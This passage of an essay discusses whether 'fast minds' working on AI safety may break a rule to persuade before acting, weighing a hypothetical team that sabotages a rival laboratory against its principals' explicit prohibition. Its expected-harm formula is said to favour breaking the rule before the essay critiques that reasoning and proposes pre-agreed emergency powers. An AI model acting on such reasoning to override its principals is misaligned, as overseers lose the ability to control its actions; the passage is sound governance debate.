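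A more serious objection is that the people who must agree to a change may not be the ones who suffer from delay. Colonists' resistance weakened the New Laws, while Indigenous workers had no say. If fast minds concluded that ordinary society was gravely mistreating digital minds or animals, they would have to persuade the people who benefited from the mistreatment.

Delay is most costly in the situation that led people to propose fast minds in the first place. Suppose a team working on AI safety concludes that a rival laboratory will release a catastrophic system in a month, and that it can prevent this only by sabotage, which its principals have forbidden. A citizens' assembly could not answer in time. Let p be the probability that the team is right, D the harm from waiting if it is right, and H the harm from acting if it is wrong. Considering only these harms, the team should act if pD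 is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (H + D)

If wrongful sabotage would do nine times as much harm as waiting, the team needs to be more than 90 per cent sure. If the harms are equal, 50 per cent is enough. When waiting could mean extinction, the required confidence can be very low.

The calculation favours breaking the rule, but it depends on the team's own estimates of p, D and H. After centuries of talking mostly to one another, its members might be 99 per cent sure of something false. Minds whose values had changed most might also be the most likely to see ordinary society's refusal as an emergency. If the team could break the rule whenever it felt sure enough, the rule would restrain only those who doubted themselves.

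The principals could instead agree on emergency powers before the project began. These powers might let the team raise a public alarm, withhold its own work, or ask governments for a temporary pause, all of which leave the final decision with ordinary people. Withholding work would make the disagreement visible, as the Spanish officials' formula "I obey but do not execute" did. But it could do harm if the work was a safeguard people needed that week.

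These powers might not stop a rival who ignored the alarm. A sponsor could reduce the pressure by securing an agreement to slow AI development before starting the fast minds, which would give the public months to consider the minds' proposals. Without such an agreement, the persuade-first rule would restrain the most cautious team but not its competitors, and a sponsor who followed it would accept some risk of catastrophe to avoid being ruled by minds that nobody had authorised.
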